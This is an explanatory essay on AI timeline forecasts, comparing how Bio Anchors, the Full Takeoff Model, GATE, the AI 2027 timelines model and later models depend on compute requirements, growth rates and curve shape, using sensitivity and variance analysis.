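Growth in spending accounted for the largest part of the difference in dates, and algorithmic progress accounted for almost as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the forecasters, who finished in October 2022, before Epoch AI's main sources on spending and algorithms appeared. The questions also didn't exactly match the model's inputs.

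Slower growth explains only part of the disagreement. It lowers the chance by 2070 from 76 to 53 percent, but superforecasters put it below 4 percent when asked directly. Some of that gap may come from the definition, since the direct question required world output to grow by more than 15 percent in a year. They gave 13 percent on a question about AGI, which did not strictly require such growth. But Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably still reject the model's assumptions.

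### What should later training runs change?

Larger training runs since 2023 have not produced transformative AI, and both models can be updated again on that result. Davidson's calendar-year version barely changes. With f at 1/300, five more years without AGI by the end of 2025 lower the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/369. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, but mostly because eleven years remain instead of sixteen.

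In the compute version, growth from GPT-3 to an illustrative run of 10^27 FLOP adds about 800 failed trials and lowers the chance of success on the next one by 7 percent. In the central version, those trials had a combined chance of success of only about 7 percent, so their failure is hardly surprising.

The Direct Approach should move somewhat more because its published results gave more probability to early arrival, including a 10 percent chance by 2025. Removing that 10 percent and rescaling the rest lowers the chance by 2030 from 57 to 52 percent and moves the median from 2029 to about 2030. Adding a run to the update has a similarly modest effect. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2023, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 10^28 in the model's units. In the reconstruction, one year without arrival at that level removes about 10 percent of the remaining probability and raises the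 median requirement by 0.8 orders of magnitude before the rescaling. Requirements of 10^35 and 10^40 each lose less than 1 percent of their probability relative to the highest ones, so the later run does not distinguish between them either.

Convergence Analysis reran Epoch AI's code with new data that changed the scaling law. In April 2024, Epoch AI researchers had recovered DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted it badly. With the corrected constants, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. Convergence Analysis warns that the code differs from the interactive version, so these dates are not an updated forecast. Even so, refitting one set of measurements lowered the median requirement by more than the formal update had raised it in the reconstruction.

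Both models also leave out what AI systems can do. When Davidson wrote, he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Progress since then could be a reason to raise those probabilities, but his rule counts each year from 2021 to 2025 as a failure, however much AI systems improved.

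## Which inputs decide the date, and were those the ones that proved wrong?

Each uncertain input in a model adds to the spread of possible dates. Analysts can work out how much each contributes by varying the inputs one at a time or by dividing the variance of the date among them. Both methods reflect only the uncertainty the modeler entered, so they can miss the input that later proves most wrong.

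### One input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input from a low value to a high one, keep the others at their central values and record how far the date moves. Suppose the compute requirement is ten orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, with a standard deviation of four. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At the central values, effective compute reaches the requirement in ten years.

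Moving the gap one standard deviation either way gives waits of 6 and 14 years, a difference of 8 years. Raising growth from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the wait from 12.5 to 8.3 years, or by about 4 years. On this test, the requirement affects the wait about twice as much as growth does.

How much one input moves the date depends on the values of the other inputs. The same range of growth rates moves the date by almost six years if the gap is 14 orders of magnitude, but by two and a half years if the gap is 6. Analysts call this an interaction, and a test that varies one input at a time can't detect it.

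### Dividing the variance

Variance attribution gives each input a share of the total spread. If the inputs are independent, then to first order:

variance of the wait ≈ (SD of gap / growth)² + (gap × SD of growth / growth²)²

With the numbers above, this is 4² + 2², or 16 + 4. If today's effective compute is known, all the uncertainty about the gap comes from the requirement, so the requirement accounts for 80 percent of the variance and growth for the other 20 percent.

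If the modeler enters growth as a single number, as Cotra did, the second term is zero and the requirement accounts for 100 percent, no matter how accurate the growth estimate is.

Each input's share depends on how uncertain it is relative to its size. The standard deviation is 40 percent of the central value for the gap and 20 percent for growth. If growth had a standard deviation of 0.4, growth would matter as much as the requirement.

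Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do the same job without the first-order approximation. Each input has two of them:

first-order index = variance of the average date as this input varies / total variance

total index = average variance that remains when all the other inputs are known / total variance

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in the forecast date that an analyst could expect to remove by learning that input alone. The total index also includes the variance from the input's interactions with other inputs. Analysts estimate both by running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs.

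The example can be solved by hand if growth is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, which keeps its standard deviation at 0.2. The first-order index is then 78 percent for the requirement and 19 percent for growth. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 3 percent, so the total indices are 81 and 22 percent.

Applying the method to a real forecast raises two difficulties. First, many models give some probability to transformative AI never arriving, as Cotra's does with its 10 percent reserve, and a date that may be infinite has no finite variance to divide among the inputs. The analyst can leave out the runs in which it never arrives, or instead estimate how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether it arrives before 2040. Second, the usual indices assume that the inputs are independent, which isn't always true.

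Tadepalli (2026) takes the yes-or-no approach in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, testing whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed number of human researchers. It did in 49 percent of the simulations. Learning one input, how fast AI systems' research output per unit of computation grows, would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty. All the other inputs together would resolve 24 percent, and the remaining 31 percent depends on combinations of inputs. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model doesn't forecast an arrival date and has no requirement prior, but its most important input is closely related to the algorithmic progress that Cotra entered as a fixed number.

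### What the Full Takeoff Model does with growth

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds replaced Cotra's fixed growth path with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. In this model, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, research spending improves software and hardware, with diminishing returns. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in research and the wider economy, which speeds up progress in software and hardware and growth in spending.

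Epoch AI programmed the model and ran its simulations. The main analysis is a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws sets of parameter values at random from the modeler's distributions. It uses 10,000 sets, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The table gives the results, with each column sorted separately.

| Percentile | Year of AGI | Years from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks |
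|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

Full automation of the economy came before 2100 in 89 percent of the runs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a different version of the analysis, with a median of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for the second column.

Epoch AI also published an "aggressive" Monte Carlo analysis that differs from the main one only in its requirement distribution, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that input. A parameter importance analysis covers the other inputs, but Epoch AI describes it as "superficial", so its ranking is not a substitute for a full variance decomposition.

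Which input matters most also depends on the output being forecast. For the time between 20 and 100 percent automation, the central input is the effective FLOP gap, which is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. One reviewer of Davidson's report thought this gap was probably the most important input to the model. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with a range of one to eight.

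In a simple version of the model, the compute gap between 20 and 100 percent automation is four orders of magnitude, which takes eight years to cross at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Adding bottlenecks in human investment lengthens this to 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and the economy shortens it to five. The Monte Carlo median is about three years, partly because the inputs are not independent. If AGI needs little more compute than developers already use, the gap can't be large. Excluding impossible combinations of the two inputs cuts the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. An analyst therefore can't simply divide the variance in takeoff time between the compute requirement and the gap.

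The model's structure clearly affected its date for AGI. Its median is ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson gives for Bio Anchors, although both use the same requirement distribution. Open Philanthropy attributes the difference to higher maximum spending, help from AI automation, and the possibility of using enormous amounts of compute to run AI systems after training. None of these is evidence about how much compute it takes to train AGI.

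### One requirement in three models

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson calls the requirement distribution the "first and most subjective factor". He took his from Cotra, as did Epoch AI in *GATE*, so the three models would agree even if her distribution were badly wrong. An independent estimate of the requirement would have to start from something other than her anchors, as the Direct Approach does.

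The number also means different things in different models, because they don't all measure compute relative to the same year's algorithms. Cotra estimated the compute required with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's written summary gives a median of 10^36 FLOP on the same basis, but the interactive version of his model applies the same 10^36 to 2022 algorithms. *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they improved by a factor of 243, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, from 2020 to 2025. The central requirement in *GATE*, 10^36.5 FLOP, would therefore be almost 10^39 with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, keeping the same number but moving the base year from 2020 to 2025 delays the forecast arrival by more than two years.

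Other inputs to *GATE* also draw on Cotra's and Davidson's work. *GATE* sets its limit on hardware efficiency using a procedure of Davidson's. In one argument for its limit on software efficiency, it compares Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human's first thirty years with Davidson's median requirement.

These limits are also very uncertain. *GATE* allows total software gains after 2025 to stop anywhere between a factor of 50 and a factor of 10^8, and describes the limit as "highly speculative". That range spans more than six orders of magnitude, compared with eight for the requirement, so even in a model that inherits its requirement, a growth input can be almost as uncertain as the requirement. If software gains stop at a factor of 50, hardware and spending have to close nearly all of the remaining gap.

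### Other people's inputs in Cotra's model

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, tests the superforecasters' growth inputs in Bio Anchors. As in the Direct Approach test, it leaves the requirement distribution unchanged.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
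| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 is about 35 percent. The doubling time of spending accounts for the largest part of the difference from Cotra's estimate. Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative system, whereas many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. The forecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, which offset some of the delay.

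Growth inputs clearly matter in this model. With the same requirement distribution, the superforecasters' most aggressive growth inputs give a median of about 2065, and their most conservative give one after 2100.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was above the forecasters' 90 percent range, and the most expensive training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024. Cotra's figure for computation per dollar was also too low, but closer.

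Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed Cotra's assumptions about both the compute needed and the compute available in 2022 and got a median of 2036. Cotra had assumed that a transformative network would need ten times the brain's computation per second, and he assumed about a third of it. He cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10 to 3 percent and on the genome anchor from 10 to 1 percent. He also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that hardware would improve slightly more slowly than Cotra had assumed.

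The earlier reconstruction of Bio Anchors gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Its median date is about 2049. Applying only Hobbhahn's changes to the requirement brings that forward to about 2038, and applying only his growth rates brings it to about 2041. Together they give about 2034, close to his published date. Both changes had a substantial effect, though the requirement mattered somewhat more.

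Like Barnett, Hobbhahn objected to fixed growth inputs. He thought they made Cotra's model overconfident, so his own forecast was wider than the one from his reworked version of the model. By December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier, so even the reworked version had come to seem too slow to him.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that the superforecaster exercise had left out the input that mattered most. He said that changing only Cotra's requirement distribution, to one he found reasonable, gave a median of around 2030. A more extreme distribution could push the date as far into the future as one liked. Hadshar, who had carried out the exercise, agreed that the requirement was the more subjective input, but replied that whether it outweighed the others depended on the reader's view. The growth inputs hardly matter for someone with Kokotajlo's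 low requirement, but for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the superforecasters' inputs delay the median by forty years. As in the worked example, the growth rate matters more when more growth is needed to reach the requirement.

### What the 2025 rerun changed

By 2025, forecasters could compare the growth inputs with several years of data. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the Full Takeoff Model put full automation at about 2040. John Crox reran it with figures from Epoch AI and got about 2030, the mean of an aggressive scenario (2026), a central one (around 2028) and a conservative one (2035).

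In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Epoch AI's numbers with the shift to 2030. But Crox had both raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He reported the effects of these changes separately and together.

| | Original growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
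| Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moves the forecast date eight years earlier, and the faster growth alone moves it about five. Together they move it about eleven, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

How many of the eleven years growth accounts for depends on whether growth or the requirement changes first. If growth changes first, it accounts for five, which is why Crox could say that it was responsible for about half. If the requirement changes first, growth accounts for only three. Averaging the two orders gives four years for growth and seven for the requirement.

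Faster growth had a smaller effect in the Full Takeoff Model than simple division would suggest. At 2.5-fold growth a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, and at 12-fold they take 11. The model already speeds up when AI begins to automate research, so faster growth at the start saves less time. It also caps the share of computer chips that a single training run can use, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner.

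The new requirement combined evidence with a judgement about how quickly automation increases with compute, which replaced Crox's earlier judgement about brains. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute. The estimate of current automation doesn't matter much, since 1 percent would have given a requirement of about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox's conservative scenario combines that 1 percent with an increase of eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to about 10^35 FLOP.

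### The growth error in Bio Anchors

Alexander applied the same data to Cotra's forecast. He writes that she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold. Over twelve orders of magnitude:

12 / log10(3.6) = 22 years

12 / log10(10.7) = 12 years

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. The forecasts assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200 percent. Correcting that input alone shortens the 22 years to 13. Correcting it after the other inputs removes six years instead of nine, which is still most of the ten-year difference. Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other main component.

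The 3.6 figure is roughly right for the growth Cotra assumed between 2020 and 2025, when she had spending rising steeply to $1 billion. After that, her inputs imply only about 2.3-fold growth a year, and still less once spending reaches its ceiling. This is why her median was in the 2050s rather than 2042, the date that simple division from 2020 gives. If growth continues at its recent pace, her later growth rates were therefore further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

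Alexander also argues that the choice between horizon anchors "doesn't register much" next to algorithmic progress, but his own figures don't support this. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. That gap amounts to almost 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, which is more than the whole growth correction, and about seven years at 10.7-fold growth.

### How an input with no width can cause the largest error

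An input's share of the variance depends on the uncertainty that the modeler entered, while the error it causes depends on how wrong it was:

contribution to the variance ≈ (sensitivity × standard deviation entered)²

error in the date ≈ sensitivity × error in the input

Sensitivity is the number of years the date moves when an input changes by one unit. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and growth is 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, raising growth to 0.66 brings arrival forward by about three years. Cotra's model was that sensitive to growth whether or not she entered any uncertainty about it. Because the standard deviation for growth was zero, a variance attribution would have given growth a share of zero. Anyone who used that result to decide what to research next would have studied only the requirement.

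Alexander thinks that if the growth inputs had been given distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified them as crucial, and the forecast would have given more probability to early dates. That is probably true, but the distributions would have had to be wider than the evidence at the time supported. The studies Cotra consulted suggested that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. Even halving every 13 months shortens the 22-year wait only to about 17 years. A threefold yearly gain means halving every seven or eight months, well outside the studies' range.

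Suppose Cotra had entered enough uncertainty about growth to account for half the variance. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 4.6, growth would need a standard deviation of about 0.21 a year. Her forecast would have been wider, and someone would have had a reason to check the growth estimates, but the recent growth rate of 1.03 would still have been more than two standard deviations above her central value.

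The usual remedy is to vary one input at a time over a deliberately generous range before deciding which inputs to hold constant. An input that moves the date by many years needs either good evidence or a wide distribution. Nostalgebraist ran this kind of check on a different growth input, hardware progress.

### Does the corrected growth rate support the requirement?

Alexander notes that Crox's rerun gives a date that "matches the current vibes", and he credits the model for how close the corrected Bio Anchors forecast comes, though he allows that Cotra's estimate of the requirement may have been lucky. No one has yet observed when AGI arrives, so he is comparing the forecast with present opinion about the date, and many of the people who hold that opinion know these models.

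Even a confirmed date would not by itself confirm the requirement, because the date depends on both the requirement and the growth rate. A forecast that starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 gives 2032 with the correct growth rate and a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, but also with the slower growth rate and a requirement of about 10^29.7 FLOP. Kokotajlo and Alexander both reach a date near 2030 from Cotra's model, one by replacing her requirement distribution and the other by replacing her growth rates. They can't both be right about the whole model, because making both changes would give a considerably earlier date.

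When compute grows faster, an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by fewer years. A standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude corresponds to about eight years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and four and a half if it grows 10.7-fold. The forecast narrows even though no one has learned anything new about how much compute is enough. It also becomes easier to test, because developers reach each candidate requirement sooner.

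Some critics reject the retrospective's premise that growth in training compute explains recent progress. One writer on the forum LessWrong argued that much of the acceleration came from letting systems compute for longer while answering a question, which Cotra's model did not measure. He estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. He also thought that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra had got it seriously wrong. Another reader replied that longer computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gives a one-off gain and leaves the long-run relationship with training compute largely intact. Alexander agrees with the reply. He accepts that something changed in 2024 but considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.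 If the critic is right, a growth rate that counts only training compute and its algorithms is incomplete, and correcting that rate could bring the forecast date closer for the wrong reason.

The corrected rate is also less certain than the retrospective suggests. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Alexander cites research in which the measured rate varies about as much with the difficulty of the task, and he uses this to explain Cotra's low figure. In Epoch AI's own *GATE*, software efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70 percent a year, which roughly doubles it annually, while Alexander uses a threefold gain. If efficiency doubles each year and physical compute grows as before, the twelve orders of magnitude take 14 years instead of 12.

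## What happens when the data are changed and the assumptions kept?

A modeler can also keep the assumptions and change the observations. Annan and Hargreaves tested their climate sensitivity estimate this way by combining their prior with invented data that pointed to 9°C, and the estimate rose accordingly. If a forecast date hardly moves when the observations are very different, the assumptions are producing it.

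Bio Anchors contains little data for this test to change, because almost its only observation about the compute requirement is that transformative AI has not yet arrived. Newer models replace the brain estimate with measurements of what AI systems can do, usually METR's time horizon. To test these models, the modeler changes the measured horizon, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the forecast date moves about as far as it would under a simple extrapolation of the trend.

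### Twenty doublings

Suppose AI will automate coding once the time horizon has doubled another twenty times, and the next doubling will take four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the wait is 80 months. If today's horizon turned out to be ten times longer, 3.3 of those doublings would already have happened, and the wait would be 13 months shorter.

Now suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so that r, the ratio of each doubling time to the last, is 0.9. For n doublings:

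wait = time for the next doubling × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Wait for 20 doublings | Saved by a tenfold longer horizon today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 months | 13 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 35 months | 2 months |

The head start saves so little time in the bottom row because it removes doublings from the end of the sequence, where each takes less than a month. With 10 percent shortening, a tenfold error in measuring today's AI moves the date by two months, while using 5 percent instead of 10 moves it by sixteen. At 10 percent, the remaining doublings can't take more than 4/0.1, or 40 months, in total, however many there are.

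### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its accompanying timelines model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, worked through the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

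The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while the other estimated a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40 percent probability to a constant doubling time and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, with no range around the 10 percent.

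With Lifland's threshold, and leaving out any help that AI gives to researchers, the formula responds to a changed starting horizon as follows.

| Starting horizon | Wait at constant speed | Wait with 10% shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, making current AI 60 billion times worse delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by eight months. As titotal points out, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite at a date that depends only on the doubling time and how fast it shortens. One could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

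A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting horizon. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved from about 2027 to 2035 because the simulation also includes runs with constant growth. The forecast therefore depended somewhat on the starting horizon, and it also depended strongly on the doubling time. On the accelerating curve, the longest possible wait is 25 months if the next doubling takes 2.5 months and 90 months if it takes nine. The test is evidence against the way the accelerating curve uses the current horizon, and against reading the peak of the distribution as a finding about current AI.

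The other method, which the authors preferred, fails the test more clearly in one respect. It starts with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up gives an 80 percent range of early 2026 to early 2027 for that date, based on a curve fitted to past scores. But titotal found that the code never used the fit, so changing the RE-Bench scores would not have changed the simulation's output. Each forecaster had instead entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

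Even the fit relied on a judgement about the highest score AI could reach. The paper set this limit at 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the best human score of 1.5, made little difference. With a limit of 1.4, the forecast would have been that AI never matches the best human.

### How well did the curves fit the past?

A model that starts from today's data can also be run backwards to check its assumptions against past data. When titotal did this with central parameter values, the accelerating curve did not match METR's historical data, and the constant-speed curve matched only loosely. The model also implied that AI assistance was making AI research in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated in the same write-up that the speedup was 3 to 30 percent.

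A better fit would not have settled the forecast. titotal fitted two curves to the same METR data, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the accelerating curve, for which the fit gave a shortening of 8.4 percent, and the other was a curve whose growth speeds up more gently. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

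The critique ends with six curves, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some points. They predict that the superhuman coder will arrive anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorses none of them and does not claim they are equally likely, so the spread doesn't measure how uncertain the date is. It does show that the eleven data points don't determine which curve to use, so the modeler has to choose.

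### What the authors conceded and what they defended

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, accepts several of these points. The strange result for 2022 came from a bug in how the code estimated AI's speed-up of research as it rose from 1.1-fold at present to 8.5-fold at the arrival of the superhuman coder. Halfway between the two, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 where Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later.

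Lifland and his co-authors corrected all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and made a few small improvements of their own. These changes moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. After the bug fix, the accelerating curve also fitted the past much better, while the constant-speed curve fitted the earliest points worse. The forecasters attributed the accelerating curve's good fit largely to luck, since they had not checked it before publication.

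But they rejected the nanosecond test. In their view, the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a modeler who lowers the current horizon must also lengthen the current doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. In the twenty-doublings example, a tenfold longer horizon would come with a next doubling of 2.8 months, and the head start would save 12 months instead of 2. For the AI 2027 curve, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would come with a doubling time of 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

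The same invented observation therefore delays the forecast by eight months or by 160 years, depending on whether the doubling time or the curve stays fixed. The right version depends on why the horizon is different. If AI had progressed less, the authors are right to shift the curve. But if METR had mismeasured every system by the same factor, the measured doubling time would not change, and titotal's version would be right.

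Shifting the curve makes the forecast respond to data, but only by relying more heavily on the curve, which AI Futures Project says it supports mainly with conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The other is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 would then take less added skill than extending it from one minute to two.

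titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, since some task would always be too hard. The authors answer that the measure is relative to people, so an infinite horizon only requires AI to manage whatever people can manage, however long it takes them. That answer is convincing on the definition, but it does not say when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland considers this conceivable but expects the acceleration to show earlier. The argument about shared skills has the same gap, and titotal points out that AI learns from examples, which are far scarcer for year-long projects than for short tasks.

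Even so, the authors concluded that 45 percent, the weight Lifland had given to accelerating growth, was too low.

### From time horizon to compute requirement

The project's next version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came out that December. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model is compute-based in the same sense as Bio Anchors, since the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches a requirement. It gets the requirement from METR's data in four steps:

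1. Convert METR's trend, which plots time horizons against release dates, into a relation between time horizon and effective compute.
2. Extend that relation to the horizon a modeler thinks an automated coder would have. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
3. Assign a share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute, reaching 100 percent at the requirement and matching an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
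4. Simulate progress, with automated coding speeding up research, until effective compute reaches the requirement.

The curvature now applies to compute instead of calendar time. If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each doubling takes d times as much as the one before:

gap between the requirement and today's compute = τ × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

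Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the horizon doubles every four months, so that τ is one third. Twenty more doublings then take 6.7 orders of magnitude if d is 1, 3.4 if d is 0.92 and 2.9 if d is 0.9. METR's measurements set the starting point, but the compute still needed depends on the modeler's choice of d. That choice is a judgement, as was Cotra's choice of how long the effective horizon might be.

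In the reply to titotal, Lifland explains that he estimated d partly from his own experience of coding. He judged how hard it is to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. Those values give waits of 44 and 13 months if applied from the start of the twenty doublings. He settled on a median of 0.92 because 0.7 fits the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. He describes his intuitions as weak evidence, though substantial compared with the other evidence available.

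### How much of the revision came from data?

With median parameters and accelerating growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay among four changes.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
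| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay, about an eighth, came from METR's 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. The authors also say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Such a revision can still be an improvement, because the old model ignored that software gains get harder to find. But a reader who saw the date move from 2027 to 2031 could easily have assumed that slower AI progress than expected explained the whole delay.

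Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, reports that replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth, while keeping his other parameters, delays the automated coder by five years to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had done recently, the date becomes 2030. In this version of the model, the measured doubling time therefore moves the date by four years, compared with five for the choice of curve. He adds that a different curve might require a different threshold, so keeping the other parameters fixed may not be right.

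Curvature matters far more under other parameter choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, reports that changing d alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Values of d above 1, which make each doubling harder than the last, can push the date back indefinitely. The model's developers had published their own sensitivity analysis and built the website's five main sliders around the most influential parameters. Users can therefore see directly how the forecast depends on curvature, which was much harder with the AI 2027 model.

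### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought time horizon too poorly defined to determine d, so he built a model that does without it. His has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took about 15 hours to construct and write up. Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = v × [ln(effective compute) − ln(effective compute at which f is one half)]

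The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with compute. When x increases from 0 to 1, f goes from 50 to 73 percent. Automation then speeds up software research:

yearly gain in software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, C is compute and S is the efficiency reached so far. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the same effort achieves more as f rises. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder software gains become.

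Kwa made several assumptions that he considers conservative. His model does not use time horizons, has no equivalent of an accelerating curve, and has AI approach full automation without reaching it. The median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, though he gives mid-2032 in one part of the note and late 2032 in another. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

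In his sensitivity tests, v and β had the largest effect, and most of the other parameters mattered little. The date falls after 2036 only if automation rises so slowly that going from 50 to 73 percent takes a 37-fold gain in effective compute. Raising β to 0.9 on its own delays the date only to 2034.

A rough version of the changed-data test gives a similar ranking. Kwa puts growth in early 2026 at fivefold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, the wait for 99 percent automation would depend on two inputs as follows.

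| Input varied over Kwa's range | Wait for 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Share of research automated in January 2026, from 50% down to 25% | 5.1 to 6.3 years |
| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73%, from 4.5-fold up to 67-fold | 3.0 to 8.4 years |

Changing the estimate of AI's present state moves the forecast date by about a year, while changing v, the assumed pace of automation, moves it by more than five. Removing the time horizon from the model eliminated the curve that runs to infinity, but most of the uncertainty about the date now comes from v. Kwa's range for v is an educated guess, like his ranges for most of the other parameters. He would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

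Kwa hoped that measurements of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, would give narrower ranges than time horizons. One AI Futures Model author replied that uplift was at least as uncertain, since there was so little evidence about its current level or trend. The same author thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall views were less certain than the model's output.

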